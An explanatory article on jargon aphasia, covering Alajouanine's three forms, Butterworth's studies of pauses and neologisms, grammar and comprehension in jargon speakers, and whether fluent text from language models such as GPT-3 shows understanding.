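# Jargon aphasia and language models: is fluent language evidence of understanding?

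## What did Alajouanine mean by jargon?

Jargon aphasia is a language disorder in which a person speaks easily, with normal rhythm and intonation, but listeners can understand little or nothing of what the person means. Aphasia is a loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. One speaker with jargon aphasia, whom researchers call RG, looked at a picture of a foot and named it correctly with the first word, but then continued with "feets", "shoe feets" and finally "the shoe itself, but the knife seems more strenuous than anything else". Marshall gives this sample in *Therapy for People with Jargon Aphasia*, a chapter for speech therapists.

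The French neurologist Théophile Alajouanine and his colleagues Sabouraud and Ribaucourt named the condition in 1952. Butterworth (1979), in *Hesitation and the Production of Verbal Paraphasias and Neologisms in Jargon Aphasia*, credits them with the name but adds that John Hughlings Jackson in England and Carl Wernicke in Germany had already described such patients in the nineteenth century. Alajouanine contributed a classification of jargon and the thesis that meaning breaks down in it, while the sounds and grammar of speech may stay fairly intact. Readers have since seen a likeness between such speech and text from large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. How close the likeness is depends on the kind of jargon and on what "fluent" and "understanding" mean.

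### The fluent and the nonfluent aphasias

In 1861 Paul Broca described patients in Paris who had nearly lost the power to speak but could still understand and gesture, and he traced the loss to damage in the left frontal lobe. Thirteen years later Wernicke described something close to the reverse. His patients, who had damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, talked abundantly but distorted or misused words and understood very little. Wernicke suspected that the condition had gone unreported partly because even experienced physicians mistook it for a state of confusion. *Language Realization in Phonemic Jargonaphasia* (Perecman, 1980) retells this history before turning to a single jargon speaker. It also describes the main types of aphasia, which clinicians distinguish by whether speech flows, whether the person understands what others say, and whether the person can repeat words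 and sentences.

| Type | Spontaneous speech | Comprehension | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | Nonfluent: slow, laboured, with a small vocabulary | Often fairly well preserved | Poor, though sometimes a little better than spontaneous speech |
| Wernicke's aphasia | Fluent, often copious, with wrong or distorted words | Poor | Often poor |
| Conduction aphasia | Fluent, with many sound errors that the speaker may try to correct | At most mildly impaired | Usually poor, and worse for longer items |

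A fourth type, transcortical sensory aphasia, looks like Wernicke's aphasia except that the person can still repeat what they hear. Marshall links jargon chiefly to these two types, which combine fluent speech with poor comprehension. According to Perecman, the neurologist Frank Benson found in 1967 that patients with damage toward the front of the brain were typically nonfluent, while those with damage toward the back were typically fluent.

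Wernicke's aphasia is a wider category than jargon aphasia, though popular accounts often conflate the two. A person with Wernicke's aphasia may produce well-formed sentences that carry no information, or may only misuse an occasional word. Perecman reserves the term jargon for speech that is largely unintelligible. Jargon can also occur without a stroke. *Neologistic jargon aphasia and agraphia in primary progressive aphasia* (Rohrer, Rossor and Warren, 2009) describes a woman with a slowly advancing degenerative disease who at first only had trouble finding words. About four years into the illness, her answers on a picture-naming test no longer had any connection to the pictures. Her answer for a spade was "adepgood", for a lobster "delkwai", and for a hippopotamus "six twenty".

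### Three forms of jargon

In 1952 Alajouanine and his colleagues distinguished two kinds of jargon, one full of invented words and one in which real words were used in the wrong places. In his 1956 paper "Verbal realization in aphasia", Alajouanine distinguished three kinds. Hadano (2013), in *Aphasia*, gives the names now in general use for two of them, and Marshall gives the modern equivalent for the third.

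| Alajouanine's name | Later name | What the listener hears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated jargon | Phonemic jargon | A stream of speech sounds with no recognisable words, or hardly any | "sanénéqueduacquitescapi" |
| Asemantic jargon | Neologistic jargon | Real words mixed with invented ones (neologisms) | "want to get our liggyburgers" |
| Paraphasic jargon | Semantic jargon | Real words that do not fit the subject | "the knife seems more strenuous" |

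"Paraphasic" comes from paraphasia, the use of an unintended word or sound in place of the intended one. Later writers use "phonemic jargon" in two senses. Marshall uses it for the undifferentiated kind, whereas Rohrer and colleagues use it for wrong or distorted words that still sound something like the target. The term "undifferentiated" avoids this ambiguity.

Only part of Alajouanine's classification fits the description people often give of jargon as grammatical speech without content. Undifferentiated jargon does not fit it. Hadano describes this type as an unbroken, constantly changing flow of speech sounds without even the small grammatical words. Because it contains no words, a listener cannot judge its word order. The French example in the table comes from Hadano, who takes it from the literature on Alajouanine.

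In neologistic jargon the grammatical frame is plain to hear. The "liggyburgers" come from a speaker who was retelling the story of Cinderella, and the invented noun has a regular plural ending and stands where a noun belongs. Butterworth's patient K.C., a 72-year-old retired solicitor, shows how few such words it takes. Of the 1,943 words in Butterworth's main analysis of one interview, 150 were neologisms, or about one in thirteen. Among the neologisms whose grammatical class Butterworth could work out from the context, 61% were nouns. Most of what K.C. said was therefore English, and the gaps fell where a listener most needs the word. (Some of the English words were wrong too, as in "I didn't late before".)

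Paraphasic jargon comes closest to the popular description, but even here "without content" is an overstatement. Each word keeps its ordinary meaning, and some of the wrong words are related to the right ones, as "shoe" is to "foot". But the words no longer fit what the speaker is talking about. Since a language model normally writes real words in grammatical order, this is the only one of the three forms that its text could much resemble.

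Perecman remarks that clinicians almost never see pure cases, and the naming test that produced "delkwai" also produced "six twenty", which is two English words. It is also unsettled whether the three forms are degrees of one disorder or separate disorders. Alajouanine and his colleagues thought they differed in kind. But Alajouanine also described a course of recovery in which undifferentiated jargon appears briefly after the injury, then gives way to neologistic jargon and finally to semantic jargon. Marshall cites studies in which recovering patients used fewer invented words over time, which supports ranking the forms by severity.

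The evidence for the full sequence is much weaker. Hadano notes that nobody had published a suitable case of aphasia showing all three stages, and that the clear reports concerned jargon after an epileptic seizure and jargon in writing. Japanese clinicians had described several patients whose undifferentiated jargon persisted. Perecman's patient KS also fits the sequence poorly, because the sound pattern of his jargon stayed the same over two and a half years.

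### The claim about meaning

Alajouanine's 1952 study of jargon came out in two parts, both listed in Butterworth's bibliography with the subtitle "Désintégration anosognosique des valeurs sémantiques du langage" (anosognosic disintegration of the semantic values of language). Le Berre (2011), in *Quelle gestion de l'anosognosie dans un service de MPR*, a French speech therapist's thesis, quotes almost the same words from a 1964 work. English summaries usually credit Alajouanine with calling jargon a "suppression of the semantic values of language", but "disintegration" is the safer word for his view, wherever the English phrase came from.

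The claim depends on whether the noun is "suppression" or "disintegration". Suppression suggests either that meaning is still there but held down, or that it has gone altogether. Disintegration can go further in one patient than in another, which suits a classification that runs from sounds without words to real words in the wrong places.

"Anosognosic" comes from anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own illness or disability. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 for patients who did not notice that one side of their body was paralysed. The 1952 title applies it to speakers who do not notice that their speech has gone wrong. Marshall finds this unawareness in many speakers of jargon but not all. François Lhermitte, who worked with Alajouanine on jargon, later wrote that the unawareness is temporary and that it encourages jargon but does not explain it. The adjective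 is better read as describing something that often accompanies jargon than as part of its definition.

Alajouanine also held that the trouble does not lie in articulation or in the ordering of words, and a fair amount of later evidence supports him. Marshall reports that most speakers of jargon keep to the sounds of their own language and combine them into permissible syllables, even when they produce almost no real words, and that some put correct grammatical endings on words they have made up. Perecman found that KS used nearly all the sounds of English and German, and that their overall frequencies correlated with those in normal speech, although he made too many sounds with the lips.

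The thesis holds up best for semantic jargon, as the exceptions mostly concern the other two forms. Hadano notes slurred or distorted articulation in most of the Japanese patients with undifferentiated jargon. Marshall also cites Butterworth and Howard, who in 1987 reported errors of syntax in jargon speakers.

Alajouanine later broadened his account. In a 1964 paper that Perecman summarises, he and his colleagues wrote that phonemic values (the sounds of words) disintegrate as well as semantic values (their meanings). They attributed the sound errors to a loss of control by the auditory images of words, the stored memories of how words sound. They explained wrong words differently, because patients with purely semantic jargon could still tell speech sounds apart. For these patients, Alajouanine and his colleagues placed the fault in "le processus qui unit pensée et langage", the process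 that unites thought and language. They had deliberately chosen people whose jargon was either all semantic or all phonemic, and they conceded that such people were not typical.

Sabouraud, who co-authored the 1952 paper, eventually rejected the thesis. In Le Berre's account, he objected in 1995 that a patient who speaks jargon may be able to pick out the wrong name for something among several names, or recognise the right one in a list of wrong ones. A person for whom words had lost their value should not be able to do either. This is a serious objection to any literal reading of "loss of meaning". It is a weaker objection to the 1964 version, which places the fault in the joining of thought to words, but it suggests that in these patients the joining fails mainly when they speak.

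Alajouanine's background helps explain why he cared so much about meaning. According to Hadano, he consistently rejected the scheme of Wernicke and Ludwig Lichtheim, in which the brain has a motor part and a sensory part for language and each aphasia results from damage to a particular part. He preferred Jackson's view that the nervous system consists of levels, and that injury removes the higher levels and releases the lower ones. On this view, the damage explains what the patient can no longer do, while the surviving tissue produces the talk. Jackson also held that words are speech only when they are related to one another in a way that states something, so a person can produce any number of words without speaking in the full sense. Similarly, Alajouanine took his patients' rapid, uncontrolled talk as a sign of "the lack of voluntary influence".

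His contemporaries disagreed about what causes jargon. Rau (1975) gave the conference paper *Jargon Aphasia* the subtitle "A Confusing State of Affairs". Hildred Schuell, an American aphasia researcher, attributed jargon to hearing. She thought patients could no longer recall the sound patterns they had learned, and could not control their speech because they got imperfect feedback from their own voices. Cohn and Neumann thought jargon results when the ordering of speech breaks down. Their view directly contradicts Alajouanine's, because he thought jargon could leave word order intact. Schuell's view is closer to his, at least after 1964, when Alajouanine also used auditory memory to explain the sound errors.

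### Two kinds of fluency, four kinds of understanding

In the clinic, fluency means that speech comes easily and in connected stretches. K.C. spoke at roughly 110 words a minute, within the normal range, and paused no more than other speakers. Someone who utters only invented syllables can be fluent in this sense. In language technology, text is fluent if it is well formed and reads naturally, so a page of invented syllables would not qualify. Neither sense requires the words to be true or relevant. The clinical sense hardly applies to a language model, since a program that prints text has no articulation or speaking effort to assess.

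"Understanding" has even more meanings. Sometimes it means that a listener can follow what the words convey. Clinicians are more often interested in comprehension, or whether a person grasps what others say or write, which they test by asking the person to carry out instructions or match words to pictures. "Understanding" can also mean that a speaker has a thought or intention behind the words, whether or not the words express it, or that a speaker notices errors after making them.

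A person can lose one of these abilities and keep others. People with conduction aphasia usually comprehend well and can tell a correct form from an incorrect one, yet their own words come out garbled. With jargon, the hardest thing to judge is whether the speaker has something to say. Marshall observes that a speaker's intonation usually makes it clear whether a question or a statement is coming, and whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed, which suggests that some intention survives. K.C. scored at a superior level on a puzzle that involves copying patterns with blocks, although he seemed unable to follow speech. The score is strong evidence against dementia, but it does not reveal what he was trying to say. Senseless speech is therefore not enough to establish that the speaker's mind is empty, and inferring from sensible text that a mind understands it requires just as many extra steps.

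### How the comparison with language models arose

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities: p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the network's numbers, using enormous amounts of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This objective has no separate term for meaning or truth, though a model may have to capture a good deal of both to predict well. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies,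 and tasks whose results they can check.

OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, was trained only to predict text. In a discussion of it on the blog Slate Star Codex, a reader said it felt alien to watch something use language perfectly without quite making sense. The blog's author replied with a video of a man with Wernicke's aphasia. He argued that such language was not inhuman, since a brain injury could leave any of us speaking the same way.

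He explained the resemblance by saying that Wernicke's area handles meaning and Broca's area handles structure and flow, which he acknowledged was an oversimplification. Alajouanine spent his career rejecting very similar schemes. When asked whether the resemblance could help us learn anything about neural networks, the author answered "I lean towards no", and he thought that GPT-3 already made more sense than the man in the video.

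The comparison concerned only output. Clinicians diagnose Wernicke's aphasia partly by poor comprehension, and no one in the exchange had tested GPT-3's comprehension. A commenter who had dealt with many such patients doubted that the man could reliably answer whether 3 is bigger than 4. Another pointed out that his talk was not random, because he was speaking about a cruise and kept mentioning water and people. One reader guessed that GPT-3 "just learns grammar more easily than word meanings". A researcher can check that guess by testing a model at intervals while it trains.

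## How does a speaker produce fluent speech without meaning?

Neurologists have given two main explanations for fluent speech that conveys almost nothing. According to the disinhibition theory, the speaker's vocabulary is intact but the speaker has lost control over it, so talk starts and continues unchecked, and wrong words that most people would hold back come out with the right ones. According to the anomia theory (anomia is the clinical term for difficulty in finding words), the speaker can't retrieve some words and says something else in their place, and the fluency hides how much of the vocabulary is out of reach.

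### Unchecked speech or missing words

Alajouanine leaned towards disinhibition as the explanation, attributing his patients' rapid talk to a loss of voluntary control. Marcel Kinsbourne and Elizabeth Warrington developed a similar view in 1963. They thought jargon seemed to run on without hesitation or correction, and suggested it was a first attempt at expression, closer to the patient's inner speech than what people with other aphasias manage to say. Butterworth reviewed these accounts before testing them, and found the boldest version in a 1974 paper by G. Rochford. Rochford argued that jargon speakers have lost no language and so are not really aphasic, but that they produce too many wrong responses and at first cannot suppress them.

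Arnold Pick, a neurologist in Prague, had already worked out the idea in more detail. In a 1931 book, he divided the path from a thought to its spoken form into six stages. Normally the thought and the planned sentence together determine which word comes next. If that control weakens, the speaker says a different word. If it weakens at the later stage of ordering sounds, the word comes out distorted, and a word with both faults may be unrecognizable. But Pick also described a pattern of recovery that fits this account poorly. As jargon speakers improve, their neologisms tend to disappear and leave silent gaps. If the speakers had kept the right words all along, they should have been able to say them once control returned. Pick concluded that jargon combines a loss of restraint with a loss of words.

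Jargon speakers almost always do badly when a tester shows them an object and asks what it is called. This looks like anomia, but Rochford argued that they may have the right name and be unable to stop themselves from saying a wrong one first. Word counts are stronger evidence for anomia. Davis Howes and Norman Geschwind found in 1964 that jargon speakers shift towards common words, and a lack of restraint alone would give them no obvious reason to avoid rare ones.

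### K.C.'s pauses

Butterworth realized that timing could distinguish the two theories. People without aphasia tend to pause just before words that are hard to predict from the context, as Frieda Goldman-Eisler showed in the 1950s. These words take longer to find, so a pause in the middle of a clause suggests that the speaker is searching for a word. If jargon is whatever comes to mind first, neologisms should appear in fluent stretches of speech, but if they stand in for words the speaker cannot find, they should follow pauses. In that case they should also mainly replace nouns, verbs and adjectives, because these include the rarer words that are hardest to find.

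The test case was K.C., the retired solicitor. Two months after his stroke, a psychologist had interviewed him on videotape for 24 minutes and had shown him objects to name, including a matchbox and a telephone. Butterworth transcribed the tape and marked every silence longer than a quarter of a second. Of the 2,230 words K.C. spoke, 164 were neologisms and 35 were real words used wrongly. The count of wrong words is probably too low, because Butterworth included a word only if it made no sense in context and was also the wrong part of speech.

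K.C. hesitated before 51% of his neologisms and 18% of his real words. People often pause between clauses for other reasons, so Butterworth repeated the count without the words that began a clause and found 47% and 10%. K.C. hesitated before 44 of his 84 invented nouns but only 36 of his 165 real ones. The real nouns were mostly common and vague. He used "thing" or "things" 22 times, and eight nouns made up more than a third of the real ones. Of the neologisms that Butterworth could assign to a part of speech, 95% stood in for nouns, verbs or adjectives.

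These figures are hard to reconcile with unchecked speech. K.C. also corrected himself, breaking off and restarting a clause 8.5 times per thousand words, compared with 4.9 times in a group of speakers without aphasia.

Still, K.C. was one patient, and nearly half of his neologisms had no pause before them. A pause also doesn't show what he was doing during it. A defender of disinhibition could reply that he was trying to hold back a wrong word, although it would then be odd that he so often ended up saying something that wasn't a word.

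### From a missing word to an invented one

Anomia explains why a word is absent, but not why K.C. said "bandicks" instead of falling silent. To find out where the invented words came from, Butterworth needed some idea of what K.C. had been trying to say. Members of the Cambridge mathematics department, some of them experienced in code-breaking, helped him interpret the transcript. He then sorted the errors by what they sounded like and calculated the average pause before each kind, counting no pause as zero.

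| What K.C. said | Number | Mean silence before it | What his search had found, in Butterworth's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real but wrong word | 35 | 0.14 seconds | All the sounds of a word |
| A neologism resembling a nearby word | 20 | 0.24 seconds | Some sounds, from the wrong word |
| A neologism resembling the likely target | 21 | 0.35 seconds | Some sounds of the right word |
| A neologism resembling other neologisms | 55 | 0.49 seconds | No sounds |

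K.C.'s delay before speaking was shortest when he had all the sounds of some word and longest when he had none. But the differences were small and reached statistical significance only on one-tailed tests, which assume in advance which delay will be longer. Another 68 neologisms fit none of the groups.

Butterworth proposed the following model of what happens whenever K.C. needs a content word:

1. K.C. has a meaning to express, and a search begins for the word that matches it.
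2. If the search yields the complete sounds of a word, K.C. says that word, even if it is the wrong one.
3. If the search yields only some of the sounds, he builds a whole word around them. This is how "doctor" becomes something like "dokumen".
4. If the search yields nothing before it ends, a "device" strings speech sounds together in an order that English permits.
5. The result then goes into the place that the sentence has ready for it and takes whatever grammatical ending belongs there.

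The device also retains sounds from its last run for a short time, so a neologism tends to resemble the one before it.

Part of K.C.'s answer about the matchbox, in rough English spelling, was "For bandicks, er, bandicks I think they are. I believe they're zandicks." He had said "backland" a moment earlier. On Butterworth's model, K.C. searches for a name and recovers none of its sounds. He hesitates, and the device puts together "bandicks", reusing sounds from "backland". The invented word appears where English requires a noun. With "they are", that noun should be plural, and "bandicks" sounds plural, although the final "s" could equally be part of the invented stem. In the next sentence the search fails again, and the device changes only the first sound, which gives "zandicks". The words around both inventions are ordinary English.

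Butterworth traced a chain from "bandicks" and "zandicks" to a similar-sounding word that K.C. produced for the telephone. The first two could be attempts at the same name, but no single intended word could explain the whole chain. Butterworth called the procedure a strategy for coping with a missing word, without implying that K.C. adopted it consciously.

The model must also explain why K.C. did not stop himself, since most people would notice that "bandicks" is not a word. Butterworth suggested that the link between meaning and sound had failed in both directions, so K.C. could not get from a meaning to the sounds of a word, or from the sounds he had just uttered back to a meaning that would have exposed the mistake. This keeps part of the disinhibition theory, since K.C. says the invented words partly because nothing stops him.

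### Is there a separate source of invented words?

The device is the most speculative part of the model. Butterworth's main evidence for it came from the first sounds of K.C.'s words. Some sounds begin more English words than others. On average, the first sounds of K.C.'s ordinary words accounted for about 4% of word beginnings in English, and so did those of the neologisms that resembled real words. For the 55 neologisms that resembled only one another, the average was 2.2%, which was not statistically different from the just under 3% expected if each of 36 possible first sounds were equally likely.

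Butterworth took this as evidence against Pick's idea that the speaker first picks a wrong word and then distorts it, since distorted words should keep more of the usual English beginnings. One weakness of the comparison is that the 55 neologisms came in chains, and several began with "z", which is rare at the start of English words. Repeating an unusual sound from one neologism to the next would lower the average even if the speaker wasn't drawing sounds at random.

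Pilkington, Keidel and colleagues (2017), in *Sources of Phoneme Errors in Repetition*, tested a simpler explanation, which most researchers now prefer. On this view, the speaker finds the word but activates its sounds too weakly, so competing sounds replace them, especially ones the speaker has just used. A mild weakness produces a slightly wrong word and a severe one produces something unrecognisable, so no device is needed. If all errors have one source, a large set of them should range smoothly from near misses to poor matches, whereas if a device supplies some of them, they should form two separate clusters, one close to the target and one far from it.

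The researchers asked people with aphasia to repeat 80 words, so that they knew every target. Twenty-five of these people were fluent and produced at least five neologisms, which the researchers took as the mark of jargon. To measure how close a nonword came to its target, they used an overlap index:

overlap = 2 × (number of shared sounds) / (sounds in the target + sounds in the response)

If a five-sound target and a five-sound response have two sounds in common, the overlap is 4/10, or 0.4. The researchers called a nonword a neologism if its overlap was 0.5 or less. When they paired nonwords with targets at random, the average overlap was 0.18. In 23 of the 25 speakers, the overlap between neologisms and their targets was higher than that by a statistically significant margin. Only one speaker's errors formed two separate clusters. Thirteen speakers also carried over wrong sounds from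 earlier responses more often than expected by chance, which could explain K.C.'s chains without a special memory inside a device.

This is good evidence that many neologisms contain traces of the right word. It does not quite rule out the device, because someone who repeats a word has just heard its sounds, whereas K.C. usually had to find them himself. Some speakers also produced fewer than 25 nonwords, too few to reveal a second cluster reliably.

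Bose, Höbler and Saddy (2018), in *Deciphering the mechanisms of phonological therapy in jargon aphasia*, found that the nonwords of a jargon speaker known as AM had little in common with their targets, particularly when he named pictures. They placed his main difficulty in the step from meaning to sound, much as Butterworth had for K.C. During therapy that drew his attention to the sounds of words, AM improved on two of three lists of names. The gains did not last, but they suggest that he could still retrieve at least some of the words. The case report *Logopenic progressive aphasia with neologisms* describes the origin of neologisms as an open question, with distorted sounds, failed word-finding or both as possible causes.

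Brain scans are loosely consistent with a failure to turn words into speech sounds. In 38 people with aphasia, Pilkington and colleagues linked jargon in repetition tasks to damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, an area that helps convert heard sounds into speech movements. Jargon was worst when the damage covered both the upper ridge of the temporal lobe and the groove below it. The researchers suggested that the groove keeps a word's sound in memory so that the speaker can check the output against it. If so, severe jargon would involve failures in both producing speech and checking it. But the links between jargon and particular sites were not statistically significant after correction for the large number of sites tested. Rohrer and colleagues proposed a similar location for jargon in degenerative disease, and suggested that stored words become disconnected from the pathways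 for speech.

### How well does grammar survive?

If only word-finding has failed, the grammar around the gaps should be normal. K.C.'s pauses suggest that it was. About 43% of them fell at clause boundaries, compared with 40% to 50% in people without aphasia. Of the neologisms that Butterworth could assign to a part of speech, 70% had the right ending or correctly had none, 8% were wrong, and for the rest the context did not show which form was needed. K.C. also invented place names with English endings, such as "Emchurch" and "Exshire".

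Speakers seem to retrieve word stems separately from the endings that the sentence requires, so an invented stem can take an ordinary ending. Butterworth cites a slip of the tongue by a speaker without aphasia, who said "You ordered up ending" when he meant "You ended up ordering". The stems changed places, but "-ed" and "-ing" stayed where they were.

Yet K.C. also said "I want everything to be so talk" and "I'm very want it". Misused grammar in otherwise fluent speech is called paragrammatism. It differs from agrammatism, in which speakers leave out endings and small words. In 1979 Butterworth attributed most of K.C.'s grammatical mistakes to wrong words. If a noun replaces an adjective, the sentence becomes ungrammatical even though its planned structure was correct.

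Butterworth and Howard (1987) later put this explanation to a harder test in *Paragrammatisms*, using about 11,000 words from K.C. and four other speakers of neologistic jargon, and about 12,000 words from four people without aphasia. They found 226 grammatical errors in the jargon and 39 in the ordinary speech. A single wrong, missing or added word could explain fewer than half of the jargon speakers' errors. The speakers who invented the most words were not the ones who made the most grammatical errors. One error, "I'm very want it", looks like a blend of "I'm very keen on it" and "I want it", so the mistake lies in how the sentence was constructed.

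Each of the speakers with aphasia sometimes produced long, complicated sentences, and as a group they used some constructions correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. Their errors therefore don't show that they had lost the rules of English. One speaker, NS, said, "My father, he is the biggest envelope ever worked in Ipswich." The structure is conversational but sound, and the only obvious error is the word "envelope." The people without aphasia also made nearly all the same kinds of error, but less often.

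Butterworth and Howard concluded that the grammatical system was intact but that its control kept failing briefly. By control they meant starting each stage of speech production, passing it the right information, checking the result and stopping. This brought Butterworth closer to Pick, although he and Howard thought disinhibition alone could not explain omitted words or blended sentences. They conceded that five speakers were too few to prove that the stages fail independently.

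Later studies of brain damage assign grammar a larger role in the disorder. Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2020), in *Agrammatism and Paragrammatism*, asked people who had had strokes to retell the story of Cinderella. Four experts judged the grammar of the 53 people whose speech they could rate. Paragrammatism was associated with damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe but not with damage to Broca's area, and the reverse was true of agrammatism. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for speaking speed.

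Many of the paragrammatic errors are mistakes in grammar, not in word meaning. In "the queen and king is there", for example, the speaker chooses the right verb but fails to make it agree with the plural subject. A follow-up study, *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* (Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues, 2023), found that people with paragrammatism also tended to have trouble understanding sentences whose meaning depends on grammar. We would not expect this if their errors were only momentary lapses in speaking.

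Yeaton, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to sequence*, tried to estimate how well each of 79 people performed the separate steps of forming a sentence. In their model, *a* is the probability that the speaker builds the right structure, *b* that the speaker puts that structure into the right sequence with its endings, and *c* that the speaker avoids a simple omission. A fully grammatical sentence then has probability *a* × *b* × *c*, and a sentence whose only fault is its structure has probability (1 − *a*) × *b* × *c*. A low *a* tended to occur with damage in the temporal and lower parietal lobes, and a low *b* with damage in the frontal lobe.

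These lesion studies are not fully independent, because 51 of the 79 people had also taken part in the 2020 study. A simpler model without the two steps fitted the errors better. Paragrammatism is also hard to judge. When the four experts in the 2020 study rated speakers separately, they agreed closely about agrammatism but only slightly better than chance about paragrammatism. Few of the people in either study had Wernicke's aphasia, so the results may not hold for severe jargon. Grammar in jargon is therefore better preserved than content words, but it is not fully intact.

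### When all the words are real

Semantic jargon differs in that the speaker finds a word, but the wrong one. Jane Marshall and colleagues titled their 1996 investigation of it "Calling a salad a federation". Someone who calls a salad a "lettuce" has nearly the right meaning, and someone who calls it a "salod" has nearly the right sounds, but "federation" is close to "salad" in neither meaning nor sound.

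Some of the apparent wrong words in neologistic jargon may be neologisms that happen to sound like English words. Butterworth pointed out that this will sometimes occur, and the "talk" in "so talk" could be an example. That is plausible for short words, but a random string of sounds would almost never come out as "federation", so the speaker must have retrieved it as a word.

The evidence against disinhibition is also weaker here. Of all K.C.'s errors, his wrong words followed the shortest silences, and they were significantly less likely than his neologisms to come after a pause. RG's error is even harder to explain by a failed search, because he named a picture of a foot correctly before going on to a "strenuous" knife. He had trouble stopping or keeping to the subject.

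The site of the damage may also differ. *Thalamic Aphasia*, a review of language disorders that follow damage to the thalamus, cites a 1984 description by Bruce Crosson. Crosson's typical patient replaces words, mostly with others related in meaning, and produces jargon made up of real words when telling a story. The thalamus lies deep inside the brain, some distance from the areas that Pilkington and colleagues linked with neologisms. This gives some reason to doubt that one fault causes both kinds of jargon.

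### Words or thoughts

When most of the errors are neologisms, the speaker has mainly lost access to the sounds of words. AM had spent the weekend watching the Queen's Jubilee on television, and his interviewer already knew that was the subject. AM said that he had watched the "magazeen" on the "hemp", agreed that he meant the television, and said that the "tween" was coming and that everyone was proud of her. A listener who knows about the Jubilee can follow most of this, so AM clearly had something to say. So did K.C. when his invented word resembled "doctor". This is less certain for the 55 neologisms that resembled only one another, because Butterworth's model assumes a meaning behind each of them that cannot be confirmed from the transcript.

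Semantic jargon could come from a problem with choosing words or with the thought itself. RG may have had a clear idea about the foot but been unable to keep unrelated words out of his sentence, or his idea may have drifted from feet to shoes to knives. Both would produce the same speech, and when a word is unlike its target in both sound and meaning, a listener can't use it to work out what the speaker wanted to say.

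## Do people who speak jargon understand others and notice their own errors?

Clinicians test comprehension and reasoning separately from speech, and K.C. did very unevenly on such tests. He had a superior score on the block-copying puzzle but could not read or name objects. Although he obeyed some spoken commands, Butterworth thought he was probably using clues from the situation.

Butterworth thought that K.C. invented words and understood speech poorly for the same reason, a break between meaning and sound in both directions. Not every jargon speaker can have this fault, because anyone who had it would understand little. Many do understand very little, but in the earlier reports that Butterworth reviewed, comprehension ranged from almost nonexistent to only mildly disturbed, and later researchers tested jargon speakers who understood nearly every word they heard.

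### Jargon with good comprehension

A woman known as GF could name almost no pictures, and her speech was unintelligible. But when she heard a word and had to choose the matching picture, she was right 97% of the time. According to Marshall, who worked on her treatment, further tests indicated that GF still knew what words meant but could not use the meaning to find the sound. In 40 short therapy sessions, she practised working out the first sound and the number of syllables of 50 words before trying to say them. She got better at naming both those words and words she had not practised, so she had kept more of her vocabulary than her jargon suggested.

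GF knew that her speech was wrong and often remarked on it. RMM, another woman with jargon, gave no sign of knowing. She never tried to correct herself, and she became angry when people failed to understand her. Yet she scored over 90% on tests of telling similar words apart, judging whether a string of sounds was a real word, and matching spoken words to pictures. With scores like these, she should have been able to hear that her own speech contained almost no real words.

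In both women, the route from meaning to sound had failed while the route from sound to meaning still worked. Butterworth's two-way fault therefore cannot explain jargon in general, though it may still be right for K.C. The scores are limited evidence of comprehension, because matching single words to pictures is fairly easy, and a person who manages it may still lose track of a long sentence or a quick conversation.

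Other jargon speakers understand written words much better than spoken ones. One man, PK, could no longer tell speech sounds apart, but he did well on most tests that used writing. When his wife asked him yes-or-no questions about his own life, his answers were hardly better than guesses. A therapist then taught her to write down single words as she spoke, keep her messages simple, and check that he had followed. Afterwards he answered 28 of 30 questions correctly. Earlier therapy to retrain his hearing had produced no significant gains, so the improvement came from the way she asked.

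KW, another of the patients in Marshall's review, could distinguish speech sounds and recognise a spoken word as real but could not say what it meant, though he had no such difficulty with written words. Semenza, Cipolotti and Denes (1992), in *Reading aloud in jargonaphasia*, described a more extreme case. After damage to both sides of the brain, their patient understood no speech but still understood writing, and was clearly better at naming things in writing than aloud. A doctor who only talked to these three people could easily have concluded that they no longer understood language in any form.

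### Brother John

Few people with jargon can explain what they were thinking while they spoke it. Brother John could, because his jargon came and went. *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (Lecours and Joanette, 1980) uses this name for a 50-year-old member of a religious order who answered readers' letters for its magazine. He had epilepsy, and his seizures disrupted his language without making him lose consciousness. He had about 12 to 15 long spells a year, each lasting between one and eleven hours. Lecours and Joanette examined him during and between spells over five years.

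At the peak of a spell, Brother John said almost nothing and could not tell French, his own language, from a foreign one. As his speech returned, it became jargon, full of invented words, for an hour or so. Then he spoke in recognisable but distorted words, which he sometimes tried to correct, and finally he had only ordinary trouble finding words. His comprehension was badly impaired throughout the jargon phase. But when Lecours and Joanette showed him a picture of a telephone during that phase, he immediately pointed to the telephone in his room and said, in French, that it was there. Then he tried to name it and produced a string of invented words.

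He could also do things that required planning. During spells he operated a tape recorder, and he cut up cigarette boxes with scissors to build elaborate constructions. He followed instructions the researchers had given him weeks before, such as recording his own speech or getting someone to telephone them. When he had to answer the phone, he shouted "Allo!" louder and louder so that the caller would blame a bad line. About three hours into one spell, when he still had obvious trouble speaking and writing, he wrote answers to twelve arithmetic problems in three or four minutes and got eleven right, including 13 × 21.

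One spell peaked as his train arrived in a small Swiss town he had never visited. He gathered his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, although he could not read the signs. He showed the clerk a bracelet that identified his medical condition, and the clerk turned him away with a gesture. At a second hotel he handed the receptionist his passport, open at the page she needed for the registration form. Later he went down to the restaurant. He could not read the menu, so he pointed to a line that he judged from its position to be neither a starter nor a dessert. The waiter brought fish, which he disliked. He ate the vegetables, went back to his room and slept until his language returned.

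The hotel story depends on what Brother John remembered and told the researchers. He would have been nearly silent at the height of a spell, so the story is better evidence about thinking without usable language than about thinking while speaking jargon. The telephone picture is more relevant, because he recognised the object, found another one and failed only when he had to name it.

Brother John said that his inner speech failed along with his spoken words. "I could not tell you more than I could tell myself," he said of one spell, though during it he had realised that someone ought to tell the janitor he was leaving. Lecours and Joanette accepted that he could think and act sensibly without words, but doubted that he could have closed his eyes during a spell and reflected on a treatise by Thomas Aquinas. Unlike most people who begin to speak jargon after a stroke, Brother John also had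 25 years' experience of his spells and knew that each would end.

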